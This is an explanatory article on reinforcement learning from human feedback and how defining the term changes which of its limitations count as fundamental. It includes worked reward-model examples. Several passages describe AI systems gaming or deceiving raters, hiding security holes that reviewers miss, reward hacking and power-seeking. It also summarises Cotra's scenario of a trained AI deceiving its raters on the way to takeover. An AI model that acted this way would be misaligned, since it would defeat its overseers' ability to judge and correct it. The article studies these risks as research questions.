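# What counts as RLHF when its limitations are called fundamental

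## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a higher reward, a number that measures how well it did. For a simple game, a programmer can write the reward as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can recognise one, so RLHF bases the reward on their judgements. OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT when it released the chatbot in 2022, and developers of most leading chatbots have used the method since.

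RLHF also has many known defects. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides them into those that improvements to RLHF could fix and those that only a different method could. This division depends on what counts as RLHF, and people use the term differently.

### The procedure, on one chatbot

Developers start from a language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Such a model continues the text it is given, but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this stage. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush's name followed by rambling, loosely related web text. Tülu 3 405B, which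 has had further training, gives only the name and the dates in office.

Part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. It is a little unclear whether this is part of RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) count it as the first of three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, whose InstructGPT models set the pattern for chatbots. Casper and colleagues also describe three steps, but theirs are collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. They treat any earlier training as an optional step zero.

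**Collecting comparisons.** Suppose a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking (Lambert's example again). The model generates several answers. One briskly tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through and a proper rest. A rater, a person who judges outputs to produce training feedback, picks the best one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contain a good deal of honest disagreement.

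People are asked to compare outputs rather than give them marks out of ten because their comparisons are more consistent. Working with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people compare two clips much more consistently than they score one.

**Fitting the reward model.** Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, put their summarising models through two million practice answers on the strength of 60,000 human comparisons. What fills the gap is the reward model, a second network that learns to predict the raters' choices. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

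$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each answer a score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If the warm answer scores 1.2 and the brisk one 0.2 (invented numbers), the gap is 1 and the model predicts that raters will choose the warm answer 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores would not change it.

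Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{C}} \Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of human comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer that won, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The fraction in front stops prompts with many ranked answers from dominating. In the running example, a rater who picks the warm answer adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the sum, and one who picks the brisk answer adds about 1.31, so the predictions that miss badly do most to move the parameters.

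The Bradley-Terry formula only approximates how people choose. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on obvious cases. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models of this kind, the models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the raters who supplied their training data and 70% of those made by other raters.

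**Optimising the policy.** The model in training is the policy, a rule for choosing outputs. It answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The raters play no part here: the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage carried no human labels at all. The quantity to maximise is

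$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drift, and the positive number $\beta$ sets its strength. On average the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has become twenty times likelier than the starting model to give the warm answer pays $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$, which leaves 0.9 of the original 1.2.

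Ziegler and colleagues give the reasons for the penalty. The reward model has seen only answers of a certain kind, and its scores mean little far outside that range. In their experiments on writing style the penalty also kept the text coherent, since they had asked the raters to judge style. (The main InstructGPT models have a further term that rewards good prediction of ordinary text, because RLHF had cost them some performance on public benchmarks. Set its weight to zero and the formula above remains.)

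Developers often repeat this loop, because a changing policy soon writes answers unlike those the raters compared. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week with fresh feedback.

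### Where the name came from

The procedure is older than its name. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. This method inferred the goal from qualitative judgements, such as "this behaviour is better than that one", instead of numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in 2017. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

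The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues contains the phrase "preference-based reinforcement learning" only in the titles of works it cites, although Kaufmann and colleagues write that the paper itself uses the term. Christiano and colleagues wrote of "human preferences". Their closest phrase to the modern name, "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback", describes other people's experiments, which used rather different algorithms.

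The method had no settled name for some years. Ziegler and colleagues, who brought it to language models, mostly used the term "reward learning". The title of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) contains most of the later name. In November 2021 *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, presented the 2017 framework as an example of preference-based reinforcement learning. One month later Askell, Bai and colleagues, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, cited the same 2017 paper for "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)". Ouyang and colleagues used the new name in March 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous at the end of that year.

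The term RLHF later came to cover more. As Kaufmann and colleagues use it, it now includes corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language as well as comparisons, though they add that there are no agreed definitions. Lambert recalls that in early 2023 the term covered much of post-training, the process of turning a text predictor into a usable product, but now describes RLHF as "just one piece" of post-training. The original meaning doesn't settle what counts as RLHF, because the paper that everyone cites for the method predates the name, and those who later applied the name to it were not trying to define exactly what the term covers.

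### Four places to draw a boundary

In standard RLHF, people judge whole answers without AI help. A reward model is fitted to those judgements and then used to train the policy. One can change any part of this process and ask whether the result is still RLHF.

RLHF methods differ in who judges the outputs. In 2017 the raters were mostly contractors with no special knowledge, although Christiano and colleagues judged the backflips themselves. Expert raters are specialists, such as physicians or programmers, who judge answers that a lay person could not assess. In AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model judges the outputs, usually by following written principles. Even the early papers include runs with no human judge. Christiano and colleagues sometimes replaced the rater with a program that read the game's true score, and Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as a "mock labeler". These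 stand-ins were used to test the algorithm, and nobody proposed them as a source of values.

Raters have always had some help. The Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging it, and the InstructGPT contractors had written instructions and a chat room where researchers answered questions. The contested kind of help comes from an AI, as in debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge whose verdict is the training signal. Ziegler and colleagues were already considering something similar in 2019. One of their reasons for moving to language was that an AI agent may need to communicate with people to get more accurate supervision from them.

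A chatbot's reward model normally gives one score to a complete answer. Process supervision collects feedback on each step of a solution, while outcome supervision collects it only on the final result. Process supervision does not seem to be a break with the 2017 method, in which raters compared clips one or two seconds long rather than whole games.

Some methods train the policy on human judgements but drop other parts of the procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people write comments on an answer, the model writes several revisions, a scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the model then learns to imitate the selected revisions. This method uses human feedback but no reinforcement learning. Lambert applies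 the term RLHF loosely, calling rejection sampling the most basic RLHF technique even though its reward model only filters answers for the policy to imitate.

These choices matter when someone blames a defect on RLHF. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people, and the researchers suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Suppose that an AI assistant had checked the facts for the raters and listed what each summary left out, and that the copying had then stopped. Casper and colleagues call a limitation fundamental if overcoming it takes a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. By that definition, the copying would be a fundamental limitation only if AI-assisted rating does not count as RLHF. The same question would arise if AI feedback,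 debate, process supervision or expert raters removed a defect.

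## How limitations are sorted into tractable and fundamental

Casper and colleagues apply the test used in the copying example to 23 problems with RLHF. They call a problem tractable if better methodology could address it within RLHF, and fundamental otherwise. They classify 13 problems as tractable and 10 as fundamental. They give their reason for each classification in an appendix, usually in a sentence or two.

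Problems classed as tractable can still be serious and unsolved. They include jailbreaks and raters who deliberately corrupt the data. Better RLHF methodology can also ease some of the problems classed as fundamental.

In Section 3 and again in Appendix B, Casper and colleagues write of the fundamental problems that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". A "not" is evidently missing, because in the next sentence they advise developers to avoid these problems by not using RLHF or to compensate with other safety measures, and in the closing discussion they state that RLHF cannot fully solve them.

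### The 23 verdicts

Six of the tractable problems concern the raters and their data. Raters may be unrepresentative, hold harmful opinions, poison the data on purpose or make careless mistakes. They may also see less than the policy observes, and the way developers gather examples can introduce biases. The remedies are mostly better selection, training and quality control, but raters with a restricted view need to be shown everything the policy observes. In one case, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and it learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it.

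Only one of the tractable problems concerns the reward model, which is difficult and expensive to evaluate. The proposed answer is to carry out "thorough and expensive evaluations". Four concern the policy: reinforcement learning is hard to get working, adversaries can exploit the trained policy, the policy inherits biases from the pretrained model, and training narrows the variety of outputs. The last two tractable problems arise from training a reward model and a policy together. Each shapes the other's data, so errors can build up. Developers must also decide how often to collect fresh judgements, since collecting them too often wastes labels and collecting them too rarely lets the policy drift to where the reward model is unreliable.

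The ten fundamental limitations, with the reasons in the appendix, are these:

| Stage | Limitation | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People cannot judge difficult tasks well | Human intelligence is limited, so people cannot properly judge superhuman models on complex tasks |
| Feedback | People can be misled, so a model can game their judgements | Nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, least of all under optimisation pressure from the policy |
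| Feedback | Quality trades off against cost | Diverse, high-quality examples, such as long conversations, take more effort |
| Feedback | Richness trades off against efficiency | More informative kinds of feedback take more effort |
| Reward model | A reward function struggles to represent one person's values | Perfect modelling of context is intractable, and a reward may be the wrong way to express human goals |
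| Reward model | A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society | "Trivial": a limitation of AI alignment itself |
| Reward model | The reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels | A finite sample cannot perfectly represent endless possible cases, and real use always differs from training |
| Reward model | Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Reinforcement learning may always exploit an imperfect reward model |
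| Policy | The policy can fail in use even if every training reward was correct | The same reason as for a reward model that generalises badly |
| Policy | Optimal agents tend to seek power | Power is a useful means for agents |

People's difficulty evaluating hard tasks is the limitation that matters most for the definition of RLHF. In one experiment, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues conclude that solving the problem would mean "no longer using human feedback in the way that RLHF does". This wording allows for a solution that uses human feedback in another way, so whether the limitation is fundamental depends on how different that use must be before the method stops being RLHF.

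What counts as overcoming a problem is also loosely defined. A footnote calls the distinction "soft", and the appendix marks five of the verdicts as marginal. Better working conditions would reduce careless mistakes, and better sampling would improve a reward model's bad generalisation, but nobody can eliminate either problem. The same facts seem to support opposite verdicts, since careless mistakes are classed as tractable because they can be reduced, while bad generalisation is classed as fundamental because it can't be eliminated. If overcoming a problem meant eliminating it, the two marginal tractable items (careless mistakes and adversarial attacks) would become fundamental. If it meant only reducing the problem to a tolerable level, the three marginal fundamental items (the difficulty of representing one person's values, and bad generalisation by the reward model or by the policy) could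 become tractable. Moving just these five items could leave anywhere from 7 to 12 items on the fundamental list, without any change to the definition of RLHF.

### The unmarked boundary

Casper and colleagues define RLHF as methods that combine three steps, from collecting human feedback to optimising the policy. They use this definition to exclude methods that train on people's written comments without a reward model, but they do not apply it to most of the remedies they discuss later.

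Section 4.2 covers those remedies, ten strategies that can "replace or combine with" parts of the RLHF pipeline. Replacing a part might produce a different method, while combining with it might leave RLHF in place, but the section does not specify which strategies would still count as RLHF. For example, it includes process supervision as a way to train models on problems with many steps, where a reward for the final result alone gives little guidance, but does not specify whether this training is still RLHF.

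AI assistance is even harder to classify, because the category includes both tools that help a person judge and prompts that automate the judging. Casper and colleagues point out that even automated feedback depends on people, who wrote the text that the judging model learned from and who control its prompts. They also question how well AI feedback works, because AI judges in three experiments disagreed with people up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time, and because someone must first make sure that the judging model is itself aligned. These doubts don't settle whether a developer who adopts AI feedback has improved RLHF or abandoned it.

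*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) adopts the classification and reproduces the ten strategies in a table, again without sorting them into improvements and alternatives. Its 2024 preprint, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, used "RLxF" for human and AI feedback together and headed its main critique "Limitations of RLxF". The journal version drops that label and changes the heading to "Limitations of RLHF", but the critique under it still covers Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of AI feedback.

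### A wider definition makes a shorter list

The effect of moving the boundary follows from the test itself, although Casper and colleagues do not spell it out. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a class of training methods, and let $F(\mathcal{M})$ be the set of limitations fundamental to it:

$$F(\mathcal{M}) = \{\ell : \text{no method in } \mathcal{M} \text{ removes } \ell\}$$

Now widen the class to $\mathcal{M}'$, which contains everything in $\mathcal{M}$ and some further methods. If no method in $\mathcal{M}'$ removes a limitation, then no method in $\mathcal{M}$ does, since all of those methods are in $\mathcal{M}'$ too. Hence

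$$\mathcal{M} \subseteq \mathcal{M}' \;\Rightarrow\; F(\mathcal{M}') \subseteq F(\mathcal{M})$$

Widening the definition of RLHF can remove limitations from the fundamental list but can never add one. For example, if the definition covers only ratings by unaided people, extending it to ratings made with AI help may take the limit on judging difficult tasks off the list.

New methods can bring new problems. An AI judge, for example, makes errors that no human rater would make. These errors are not fundamental to the wider class, because that class still includes ordinary RLHF, which has no AI judge. But a developer who replaces human ratings entirely with AI feedback is switching to a different class, not widening the old one, and the new class may well have more fundamental limitations.

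A shorter list of fundamental limitations also does not mean that any method has improved, because renaming a training procedure does not change the model it produced. Even if the list were empty, every method could still have defects, since avoiding each limitation might require a different method. For example, comparisons are quick but do not record how much better the preferred response was, while numerical ratings record this but take more effort. Some form of RLHF avoids each defect, so neither is fundamental on its own, but Casper and colleagues classify the trade-off between richness and efficiency as fundamental.

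Theorists tend to specify more carefully which methods a limit covers. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a limit on every algorithm that learns only from comparisons. They treat a pretrained model as a stock of skills, and further training as learning which skill to apply to which query. Even with raters who never err and unlimited comparisons, for any pretrained model and any such algorithm there are goals for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. Standard reinforcement learning reaches the best model, given unlimited time and data, if it can observe how good each answer is, even with some noise.

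Zhao and colleagues call this limit fundamental, and it is fundamental to methods that learn from comparison data. These methods only partly overlap with RLHF, since they include direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, and exclude RLHF from numerical ratings. A limitation can therefore be fundamental in Zhao and colleagues' sense and tractable in Casper and colleagues' sense.

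### An example with numbers

Casper and colleagues give a small example of comparisons going wrong. Raters always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in 40% of examples, but overlook its merits in the other 60% and value it at 0. Most comparisons therefore favour A, although B has the higher average value.

The rest of this example is an extension of theirs. Suppose that B is really worth 10 every time, and that the reward model cannot tell when a rater has overlooked something. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns a gap of

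$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The policy magnifies this. The optimum of the training objective given earlier multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A policy that starts out choosing A and B equally often ends up choosing A about 98% of the time, even though A is worth a tenth as much as B.

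One remedy is to ask raters for numerical scores. A then averages 1 and B averages $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0 = 4$, so B wins. People still judge the outputs without AI help, a reward model still learns from their judgements, and training still optimises the policy against that model. Casper and colleagues also count numerical ratings as a form of RLHF feedback. The remedy is plainly a form of RLHF, so the defect is tractable whichever definition one uses.

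*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives the general explanation. Learning from comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect rewards an option for each rival it beats, whatever the margin. In the example, A ranks higher because it wins more often, even though it wins by only 1 and B wins by 9. Fitting numerical ratings instead ranks options by their average value. The difference matters whenever a minority has a lot at stake, like the paper's low-income students, who badly wanted information about Pell Grants, a form of US student aid.

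Because numerical ratings are inconsistent, Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. In their three-prompt example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while its rival does better on the other two prompts by 0.2 each. The rival therefore wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can always find the most preferred model, and that training on the payment judgements does find it, given enough data. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements, and raters reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a comparison.

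Whitfill and Slocum call their method Cardinal Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and describe it as a small modification. Slocum also helped produce the 2023 classification. The missing margins are a tractable limitation under that classification, because a form of RLHF supplies them. The trade-off between richness and efficiency remains, but the loss of efficiency is small in this case if the raters' estimate is right.

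Another remedy is to give the raters an AI assistant that points out B's merits. Suppose this cuts the miss rate from 60% to 30%. Plain comparisons then favour B, with a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. People dispute whether this remedy counts as RLHF, but so far the answer makes no difference, because numerical ratings already solve the problem.

It begins to have consequences when the task is harder. If unaided raters miss B's merits 95% of the time, B's average rating falls to 0.5 and numerical ratings favour A as well:

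| How often raters miss B's merits | Comparison gap in B's favour | Average rating of B (A gets 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 7 |
| 60% | −0.41 | 4 |
| 95% | −2.94 | 0.5 |

Comparisons favour B only if raters miss its merits less than 50% of the time. For ratings, the threshold is 90%. Above a method's threshold, hiring more raters of the same kind only makes the wrong result more certain. A developer who knew the miss rate could correct for it, but Casper and colleagues argue that people's errors in judging superhuman systems are very difficult to model. An AI assistant that reduced the miss rate to 30% would still make both methods favour B. If nothing else would, the limitation is tractable for those who count AI-assisted rating as RLHF and fundamental for those who do not.

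The classification also depends on why raters overlook B. If they are rushed, the problem is careless mistakes, which better working conditions would address. If the screen hides the relevant facts, developers can show them. Both problems are tractable. The example falls under the fundamental limit on judging difficult tasks only if the raters cannot understand B's merits. A developer might not be able to tell the cause from the feedback alone.

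### Fundamental to RLHF or peculiar to it

Whether RLHF can get rid of a problem is separate from whether the problem is peculiar to RLHF, meaning that no other method has it. The examples in the 2023 classification suggest that the fundamental limitations are not the peculiar ones. The two problems it calls "rather unique to RLHF" come from training the reward model and the policy together, and both are listed as tractable. Casper and colleagues describe the challenges with policies, including the tendency to seek power, which is listed as fundamental, as instances of broader problems in machine learning.

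The clearest case is the claim that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. The list marks it as fundamental, but the appendix describes it as a broader limitation of AI alignment "instead of being a fundamental limitation with RLHF", which, taken literally, contradicts the label. The limitation still counts as fundamental under the test, because if no method can remove it, no form of RLHF can. But the practical advice fails, because developers who stop using RLHF will face the same problem with whatever method they use instead.

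Part of this limitation may even be tractable. *Position* (2025), a paper on trade-offs within RLHF, reports a proof by Chakraborty and colleagues that one reward model cannot capture the preferences of all users. It also describes a response, MaxMin-RLHF, which models several groups of users and optimises for the group that fares worst. This method drops the single reward function but still uses human feedback and is still called RLHF. Groups with conflicting views still cannot all get what they want from one system. Casper and colleagues say the same of every scheme for combining preferences, and compare it to democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone.

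A critic who defines RLHF broadly will find it harder to show that RLHF cannot fix a problem, but easier to blame the problem on RLHF. Widening the definition shortens the list of fundamental limitations, as shown above. It can only lengthen the list of limitations peculiar to RLHF, because fewer methods are left outside the definition to share them. If only methods with a learned judge, human or AI, suffer from some defect, then the defect is peculiar to RLHF when the definition includes AI feedback, but not when it covers only learning from human judges.

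### Carrying the list over to other methods

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) applies the classification to RLHF "and, by extension, all preference-based approaches including Constitutional AI". A limitation that is fundamental to a wide class of methods is also fundamental to every narrower class within it, but the reverse does not follow, because a limitation that is fundamental to RLHF may be solvable when other methods are allowed. Extending the classification therefore requires a separate argument for each limitation.

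Pierucci and colleagues do supply some new arguments. A policy can learn to look harmless to an AI judge, much as it can learn to please a person, so judgements can still be gamed. Written principles may be richer than comparisons, but training still reduces them to one score per answer, so the difficulty of representing values with a reward function remains. Conflict between groups carries over as well. These arguments are reasonable, but the paper's discussion of the classification offers none for the limit on judging difficult tasks, which it attributes to limited human intelligence. This limit seems the most likely to change with an AI judge, so it most needed a new argument.

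*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI safety, instead recommends assessing the limitations of RLHF, direct preference optimisation and AI feedback "method by method", because the three differ in objective, data and implementation. The one concern they share is that each optimises a stand-in for what people want. *EvalSafetyGap* treats a gap between the stand-in and the goal as something to measure in each case, whereas Casper and colleagues regard reward hacking as a standing possibility with any imperfect reward model. Assessing one procedure at a time also avoids the naming problem, because an experiment can measure how often contractors miss B's merits, with or without an AI assistant, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone calls the procedure.

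## The view that RLHF means rating by unaided humans

Many people who predict that RLHF will fail on advanced AI use the term only for training on the judgements of people who have no AI help. The best known is Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences and later became head of alignment at OpenAI.

In 2023 Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale". He had just described RLHF as showing samples to a human and asking which one they prefer, which assumes that people can tell which response is better. Leike thought they mostly could at the time, because ChatGPT's tasks weren't very complex, but expected that to change as AI systems took on harder work. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, from the same year, he called this a widely shared belief. Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu had already written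 in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that RLHF "has a fundamental limitation", meaning its assumption that people can judge the responses. They were not applying the test that Casper and colleagues proposed a year later.

A model that writes no bugs earns the same reward as one that writes only bugs raters overlook, so a developer cannot tell from the ratings which one training has produced. Leike worried that a capable model also learns from the feedback which bugs people miss, and so where it could hide a security hole.

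### What "naive" and "baseline" mean

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model on which to test this prediction. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for the human rater. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples, making some errors. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels, and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

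$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

If, hypothetically, the supervisor scores 60% and the larger model scores 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, the larger model has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%. GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap on language benchmarks when trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. The results were much worse for reward modelling on ChatGPT data, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work.

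In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described these results as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. He added that they support this only by analogy and don't prove it, because people differ from small models. The real problem may also be harder than the experiment. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models' pretraining data already included human-level work, and that a future model may imitate human errors more easily than these models imitated a small model's errors.

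"Naive" in this paper describes how the larger model learns from the labels as well as who supplies them. Burns and colleagues tried to improve the learning without strengthening the supervisor. One method added a training term that encourages the larger model to make confident predictions, which raised the recovered share to nearly 80% on language tasks. If something similar worked with human raters, unaided people could train a model on tasks they cannot judge well, and the limitation would be tractable even under the narrowest definition of RLHF. Leike calls the extreme version of this hope "RLHF YOLO", which means collecting ordinary feedback and trusting the model to work out what people value. So far the evidence is against it, since none of the techniques came close to closing the gap on reward modelling. But whether RLHF can scale also depends on how models generalise from imperfect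 labels, so the narrow definition alone does not prove that it can't.

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains an AI scientist, Alex, on human feedback across many kinds of task. The raters make systematic errors of judgement, so Alex can sometimes get more reward by deceiving them, and a model that understands its own training would realise this. Cotra thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead, the training method keeps producing more capable models, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She calls the last assumption "naive safety effort", but the term doesn't mean that raters work unaided. Her training method, which she calls "baseline" human feedback on diverse tasks, allows them a fair amount of help.

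Other writers call the plain method "vanilla" RLHF. These adjectives can mislead, because people also narrow the term by algorithm. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a reader complained that "RLHF" was becoming confusing because some people used it only for PPO against a reward model, while others used it for any reinforcement learning on rewards from human reviewers. Both groups had human raters in mind.

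### The case for the narrow definition

One advantage of the narrow definition is that it names something researchers can test. In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggested taking a chatbot's answer to a real request and making a second version with a flaw inserted. Each evaluator looks for the flaw in one version, either alone or with an AI assistant. The prediction that RLHF will fail is about the control group, the evaluators who work alone, so using the same name for both groups would be confusing. The test covers only the ratings, though, and Burns and colleagues found that a model can turn out better than the labels it learned from.

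The narrow definition also makes clear which method a critic is criticizing. Suppose a critic says that raters will never find every security hole in a million lines of code, and a defender of RLHF answers that an AI will help them. Under the narrow definition, the defender has accepted the criticism and proposed a different method, but under a wider one, it sounds as if the critic was wrong.

Conversely, a modest claim about the wide sense can lend support to a bolder one. Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022) separated the narrow sense from a much broader one. A commenter, davidad, replied that RLHF narrowly construed is obviously not enough for alignment, and that RLHF very broadly construed is obviously useful. For davidad, the disputed question was whether methods that use RLHF as a building block are promising, and davidad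 feared that careful arguments on the easy questions would make readers too confident about this harder one. Shlegeris answered that people do conflate these questions, and that some of the supposedly easy answers are controversial.

Any definition keeps the target of the criticism fixed if people stick to it, so this is partly an argument for choosing one and writing it down. The narrow definition has the advantage of matching the assumption being criticized, which is about what people can judge by themselves. But if davidad is right that almost everyone already accepts the conclusion, proving it again achieves little.

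The third argument is about credit. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a recent example. According to this essay, AI has arguably passed the level at which people can supervise it reliably, yet alignment is still improving, so the field has avoided a plateau "as RLHF runs out of steam". The essay links this to the use of models to monitor other models, which is possible because they have shown little sign of scheming or colluding. If people called all of this RLHF, the same history would look like a success for RLHF, and a developer who had only human contractors might feel safer than the evidence justifies. (The graphs show the author's intuitions and not data, so they are weak evidence that unaided rating has reached its limit.)

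OpenAI warned in 2022 that an AI assistant that helps with evaluation could amplify its own biases and vulnerabilities. This is a risk of assisted rating, so it would be unfair to count it against contractors who work alone.

It isn't always possible to divide the credit so neatly. Leike suggested training a bug-finding assistant with RLHF, because a person can check a reported bug far more easily than find every bug in a program. His team at OpenAI later trained a critic this way. If such a critic lets people supervise harder work, ordinary RLHF deserves some of the credit. A defender of the narrow definition can reply that RLHF gets credit only for training the critic, and assisted rating gets credit for the harder supervision. That seems right, but it requires keeping track of how developers trained each part of the system.

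### How much help is too much

Even the InstructGPT contractors had written instructions, so a definition that ruled out all help would rule out the method that Leike was describing.

Cotra's baseline goes further, letting raters use a compiler to catch bugs, rely on the score in a game, consult experts, or try out the model's business advice and see how it goes. She excludes advanced versions of debate and similar schemes, but calls the boundary "fuzzy". Her example is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web. Because it lets people put questions to an AI, she expects even the baseline to include simple AI help. OpenAI's 2022 plan, however, lists assistance for human evaluation separately from ordinary training on human feedback, and it puts a model that browses the web and supplies quotes in the first category. Cotra's baseline therefore includes a kind of help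 that OpenAI did not treat as part of plain RLHF.

There are at least four places to draw the line:

| What raters may not have | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Any help | Excludes the training of InstructGPT |
| Any AI help | Search engines and other everyday software contain AI |
| Help that reliably keeps up with the model | Makes it almost true by definition that RLHF cannot keep up |
| Help that improves as the model improves | Some fixed tools can check even superhuman work |

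The third line is close to Cotra's. She calls a version "advanced" if it lets supervision keep pace with the model so reliably that the model cannot find ways to deceive its supervisors. This suits a warning about what could happen if nobody develops such methods, but it would be unhelpful as a definition of RLHF, because any assistance that worked would no longer count as RLHF.

The fourth line follows from Leike's reasoning, although he does not propose it as a definition. He told 80,000 Hours that people do not automatically get better when AI does. Written instructions and compilers do not either, but an AI assistant can, because a developer can build a new one from each new model. On this view, a rater with a fixed set of tools counts as unaided, even if one of the tools contains some AI.

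Even this line has exceptions. Leike observed that nobody needs to understand a chess program's strategy to see whether it won. Similarly, a program that checks formal proofs can stay the same while the proofs get harder. People who hold the narrow view can answer that their prediction concerns tasks with no such check, such as deciding whether a plan is wise or a long report is honest. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim narrower than "RLHF won't scale", which isn't limited to certain tasks.

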